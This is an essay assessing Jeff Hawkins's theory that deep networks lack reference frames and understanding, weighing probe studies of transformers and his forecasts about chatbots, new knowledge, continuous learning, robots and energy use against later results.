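Vafa and other colleagues set a harder test in 2025. A person who understands Newton's law of gravity can use it for more than predicting where a planet will be next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be

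F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>

where *G* is a constant, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different nonsensical law in each sample of solar systems. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) and did not depend on distance at all. The same search found the correct law when Vafa and colleagues applied it to predictions based on the true masses, positions and velocities.

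They tested Othello networks in a similar way and found that the networks tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This qualifies the result of Li and colleagues, because a network may have a representation of the board that it can use to predict moves, yet not rely on it when learning something new.

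Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how Vafa and colleagues wrote down positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, with an R² of about 0.998, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. One given only the last two positions encoded the force, with an R² of 0.999.

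This evidence comes from probes, so it does not show that the networks would apply the law of gravity to new problems, but it makes the original failure look less like a general limit of transformers. It also gives Hawkins some support, because the improvement came from building in the structure of space and time instead of having the network learn it. The network with the longer history predicted orbits better, so training for accuracy alone did not push it toward learning the force.

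### Structure in current language models

The taxi and orbit networks each learned from one narrow kind of data. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied 11 general-purpose LLMs, the largest with about 70 billion weights. The researchers gave the models short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the statements only implied. When they replaced the activations for Beth with those for Eve from another family, the models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The researchers found that the models add together separate patterns for a person's name and family role. This resembles how Hawkins's columns pair features with locations.

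Qin and colleagues then tested whether the roles are locations in a coordinate system. If they are, the model should compute Carol's location relative to Alice as it processes the text, much as an animal updates its position while walking. Alternatively, the model might store only the separate links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and join them when someone asks a question. The researchers took the activations for the second link from a text in which Beth was Alice's mother and put them into a text in which Beth was Alice's daughter. If Carol's activations contained her location relative to Alice, the answer should have changed. Mostly it didn't, so the models were joining links. In some conditions, especially with family trees, the answers did shift towards the other text, which suggests that a model sometimes combines the two methods to a small extent.

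The evidence from explicitly spatial tasks is also mixed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes for spatial facts reached an R² of at most about 0.40, and that changing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers. But the spatial information faded quickly, and tasks about relations, orientation and coordinates shared little of it. In Hawkins's account, a brain's map serves all of these tasks.

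### What would count as a reference frame

Whether these networks have reference frames depends on how strictly the term is defined. In the weakest sense, a network has one if someone can read a position out of its activations. Llama-2 and the Othello and taxi networks all meet this condition, but it is easy to meet. Beckmann and colleagues predicted latitude and longitude from an untrained copy of the taxi network with an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.99 after training.

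A more serious requirement is that the network computes with a coordinate system. Hawkins, quoted on the website The Information Philosopher, describes the brain's model of the world as one in which "everything has a location relative to everything else". A list of links between neighbours does not meet this requirement, because finding the relation between distant things takes a search. Baumgartner's exploring network meets it most clearly. The wandering taxi network comes close, since it uses both its position and the direction of its destination, though Beckmann and colleagues did not show that it uses the latitude and longitude they could read from it. The interventions on general-purpose LLMs show that they use some spatial information and some relational structure, but not that they use a single coordinate system.

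Hawkins's theory also requires movement to update the position. Whittington and colleagues' network does this by design, and the taxi network learned to do it. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues fitted one simple rule that turns the taxi network's activations at one intersection into the pattern for the next. The rules gave the right answer 89 per cent of the time at intersections left out of the fitting. The network produces the moves itself when it generates a route, and Hawkins does not insist that movement needs a body. But unlike a finger moving over a cup, the taxi network senses nothing along the way that could correct a mistaken position.

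Hawkins's third premise, that deep networks have no reference frames, is therefore false in general, because small transformers have learned working ones through ordinary training. The premise remains plausible for LLMs if a reference frame must be a unified coordinate system that movement updates. The evidence on LLMs is limited, because Qin and colleagues used short puzzles, most of them not spatial, and had the models answer immediately. They note that a model may refine its map as it goes if it writes out its reasoning first.

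Hawkins also requires continuous learning, and even full success in such tests would not meet that requirement. An LLM holds the family structure it builds from a prompt in its activations, and loses it when the text is gone. Llama-2's map of the world lasts, but only because it is stored in weights that are fixed after training.

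## Hawkins's claims about chatbots and the record since ChatGPT

Hawkins thinks that a machine's internal workings limit what it can do, and since 2021 he has several times predicted what the limits of deep networks will be. Some of these predictions are specific enough to compare with what the systems have done since.

### What he predicted

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins noted that language networks could already write short paragraphs that were hard to tell from a person's. He still held that deep networks have no knowledge. A Go program doesn't know that Go is a game, and a network that labels photographs of cats doesn't know that cats have lungs. He concluded that such networks were "not on the path to having the ability of a five-year-old child", who knows how liquids spill and that paper can rip. He also wrote that a network could learn to play Go or drive a car, but not both.

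Hawkins discussed ChatGPT in Sima's *AI will not destroy humanity*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2023, since it treats ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as a recent arrival. Hawkins said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and can only play back text based on what people have written. Without the ability to move and interact with the world, he said, ChatGPT "will forever be limited in what it can do". He added that he was not against such systems, and that Numenta had created technology that made them much cheaper to run. A forum thread, *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, traces the same answer to a Q&A on Numenta's website. His company therefore stood to gain from both language models and the alternative to them.

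In a November 2024 essay in Fast Company Middle East, Hawkins made his most testable claim, that deep learning models "can't discover new knowledge". He expected them to remain valuable for particular tasks, and thought they might outdo people at language as calculators do at arithmetic. In early 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show, he imagined robots building a habitat for people on Mars. He did not expect these robots to run on deep networks, because they would have to solve unforeseen problems on the spot by experimenting with whatever tools they had.

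In February 2026, Hawkins appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* to explain why his project could produce models that understand the world much more as people do. The BBC's summary contains no new forecast. A month later, Burger, Ahmad and Fusi debated the same question on a Microsoft Research podcast, *Will machines ever be intelligent?* Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief technology officer, called LLMs savants but said they are not intelligent in the way a three-year-old is, because a three-year-old is curious, learns constantly and can learn almost anything. Einstein was once three and went on to transform physics, and Ahmad doubted that a transformer could do the same. Ahmad's emphasis on the ability to learn differs from Hawkins's 2021 comparison, in which a five-year-old was ahead of the machines in everyday knowledge.

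### General ability

The claim about Go and driving was the first to fail. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), by Reed, Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind, described a single network that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It was worse than specialised systems at many of these tasks and did not combine Go with driving, but Hawkins's point was that one network could not have such different skills.

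In 2021 Hawkins gave inflexibility as the biggest reason people did not consider AI systems intelligent, since each could do only one thing. That is no longer true, because later systems are far more general. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still leaves most of the projects below a professional standard.

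His examples of missing knowledge are out of date too. A current LLM can easily explain that Go is a game and that cats have lungs. Hawkins can reply that it has only words for these things and no model behind them. That is a claim about its inner workings, and the evidence is mixed. But "no knowledge" was wrong as a prediction of what deep networks would be able to tell people about the everyday world. A five-year-old can also pour a drink and use glue, and whether a machine can do the same depends on the state of robotics.

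### New knowledge

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's LLM, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

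Claude made the discovery with Levent Alpöge. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end. But nobody had written this proof before, so Claude cannot have been repeating human text.

Hawkins prepared a defence against examples like this in his 2024 essay. He argued that the answers given by AlphaFold, a deep network that predicts the shapes of proteins, were in some sense already in the data from experiments that people had designed and run. The same argument would mean that no human mathematician has ever discovered anything, because the axioms already imply every theorem. This is especially awkward for Hawkins, who says people learn mathematics by moving through a space of concepts.

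His stronger point is that most science needs data that someone still has to collect. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), with eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the new data they produced. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

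These experiments took place entirely on computers. Hawkins wrote that a model trained on every scientific paper could not determine whether there is life on Mars, because somebody has to go there and look. That is true, but it is also true of a biologist who only reads papers. The example shows that a scientist needs instruments, but it is little evidence on whether a deep network can be a scientist. As a general statement, "can't discover new knowledge" is false. Hawkins may still be right that physical experiments will slow discovery in fields that depend on them. This was part of his objection to Sam Altman's forecast that AI would make the discovery of all of physics commonplace.

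Progress could also slow for other reasons. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, starts with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's models solved it in 88 hours, three years after the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Mukunda warns against assuming that this trend will continue, because the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more.

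Ahmad's doubt about an artificial Einstein still stands for now, because proving an old conjecture is different from inventing a new theory of physics. But it is much narrower than the doubt Hawkins expressed about ChatGPT, and very few people would pass Ahmad's test.

### Learning after training

Hawkins has a better record on continuous learning. Ahmad (2023) complained in *Today's cutting-edge artificial intelligence is based on neuroscience* that a model keeps making a mistake until developers retrain it. In the March 2026 podcast, Doug Burger of Microsoft Research still listed continuous learning among the things current systems cannot do. Whether Burger is right depends on where the learning is supposed to happen.

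An LLM can learn from the text in its context window. Nicolò Fusi, also of Microsoft Research, gave the example of telling a model a password and then reading it the whole of the *Odyssey*. A transformer can still retrieve the password afterwards through attention, whereas a person would probably have forgotten it. This kind of learning is immediate and doesn't overwrite what the model already learned, but it is lost once the text is no longer in the context window.

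Software can make it last by saving notes or old conversations and giving them back to the model later. Burger once asked a model to describe how he thinks, and felt the page it wrote showed a better understanding of him than his own. Ahmad attributed this to the thousands of chats the model presumably had to draw on. Stored text works well for facts and preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Burger's favourite passage in *On Intelligence* is about a staircase on which someone has corrected the height of one step. A person used to the old stairs stumbles the first time, wobbles the second, and by the fourth no longer notices. Reading a note saying the step is higher would not train a person's balance in the same way.

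The third place is the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use a model, whereas a brain never stops changing its connections. Ahmad described a study of one part of the brain in adult mice, in which new connections replaced about 30 per cent of the existing ones every four days. The strong connections stayed, and those replaced were mostly weak. He thinks the brain constantly makes speculative connections and keeps those that prove useful.

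Hawkins was therefore right that deployed networks do not learn continuously as brains do. He overstated the point in 2021 when he wrote that adding one object to a vision network means retraining it from scratch. Developers can train an existing network further, as the comparison with Monty showed, though it may lose what it learned before. His larger mistake was expecting fixed weights to keep machines inflexible. Models with fixed weights have become flexible anyway, partly because text and notes let them do some of what he thought required changing connections.

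### Movement and robots

In his best-known remark about ChatGPT, Hawkins said it would be limited unless it could move and interact with the world. The ChatGPT of 2023 mostly produced text, but today's agents also run programs, search the web and receive the results. These agents move by Hawkins's broad definition of movement, which doesn't require a body.

Ahmad raised a subtler objection in the podcast. Burger had suggested recording everything a person senses in a day and training many small transformers on the recording. Ahmad replied that a recording cannot replace surroundings that respond to the learner, because a learner that acted differently from the person recorded would have sensed different things. This is a good argument against relying on text alone. But developers also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever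 led to success. When those tasks involve using software, the model's input depends on its previous actions. The model still lacks a way to keep changing its weights as it works, so here the movement criterion overlaps with the one about continuous learning.

Hawkins could reasonably claim some credit, since LLMs became more capable as they began to act. But he would then have to accept that developers gave deep networks the ability to act without replacing them with something built like a brain. If he insists instead that only physical movement counts, he abandons his own definition and would struggle to explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a system with no body.

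His doubts about physical movement remain the most plausible. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that a single deep network could control wheeled, two-armed robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training. The robots still made mistakes, and tidying a bedroom is much easier than repairing a broken tool with improvised parts. In January 2026, NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had driven about 450 metres on Mars along routes planned by Claude, a large language model. But the planning took place on Earth, and engineers checked the routes before sending them.

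Neither result comes close to building a habitat, so it is too early to judge Hawkins's forecast about Mars. No brain-based machine does better either. In early 2025, Monty could not yet manipulate objects.

### Data and energy

Rutt, the host of the 2025 programme, proposed testing whether an AI system could learn to drive from the same experience as an ordinary 17-year-old and no more. He said that a teenager who has spent years in the back seat, mostly not watching the road, becomes a tolerable driver after a couple of weeks of practice, and that this test always silences LLM enthusiasts. Viviane Clay agreed that deep networks would fail it, and said that her one-year-old son could copy something after watching her do it once.

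LLMs also train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported training its largest model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is over 3,000 times as much text. A person also learns from sights, sounds and touch, which this count leaves out, but much of that experience has little to do with the subjects on which LLMs are expert. Hawkins's claim that brains learn from far less data has held up well.

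Needing a lot of data does not necessarily limit the machines' abilities. Developers need to collect the data only once and can then copy the trained network as often as they like, while every teenager has to learn to drive separately. The need for data becomes a limit where data is scarce or expensive, as it often is in robotics, which is another reason to take Hawkins's doubts about robots more seriously than his doubts about chatbots.

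The neocortex has about 70 trillion synapses and runs on about 12 watts. Ahmad estimated in the podcast that, if one synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, a network of the same size would need about a megawatt on today's most efficient chips, or some 80,000 times as much power. But no one has shown that a network needs 70 trillion weights to do what people do. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion, less than 1 per cent as many. Fusi objected that comparing efficiency means little unless both systems do the same task, and that finding a password in the *Odyssey* is a very different kind of computation from anything a brain does.

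Comparing energy use per task can give a different result. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses that much in about a minute, and people would need longer than that to write many of the answers they ask for. The figure leaves out training, and agents that work for hours use much more. Brains are probably more efficient for their size, as Hawkins and Ahmad say, but whether they use less energy depends on the task.

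### What performance can show

Hawkins had already answered such achievements in 2021, when he wrote that success at one task or a handful of tasks doesn't measure intelligence, because what matters is how a machine learns and stores knowledge. On this view, even a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis might not be intelligent, and only looking inside it could settle the question, as with his two toasters.

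Like Hawkins, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell separates performance from intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explains why AI doesn't think or reason like a person and calls for better ways to measure machine cognition. Fusi, by contrast, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives in a variety of environments. He considers LLMs intelligent already, though unevenly, since they can prove difficult theorems and still fail at fairly basic tasks. No experiment can decide between his definition and Hawkins's, because the two men disagree about what the word should mean.

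But Hawkins does treat behaviour as some evidence of intelligence. In the same chapter he writes that the more complex a car's driving is, the more likely an intelligent agent is in control. By that reasoning, LLMs' achievements over the past two years should make him think it more likely that they have something like intelligence, even if those achievements can't settle the matter.

The reply also does not support his forecasts. His claims that deep networks could not discover new knowledge, and that one network could not learn two very different skills, were predictions about what they would be able to do. If LLMs now do these things without being intelligent in his sense, then doing them does not require his kind of intelligence. His definition becomes less useful for predicting what machines will do next the more firmly he holds to it.

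Hawkins expects AI built on the brain's principles to replace deep learning as the field's central technology. In *A Thousand Brains*, he wrote that general-purpose machines of this kind would dominate in the latter part of the twenty-first century. There is little sign of this change so far, since the leading systems are all deep networks, but by his timetable it still has decades to happen.
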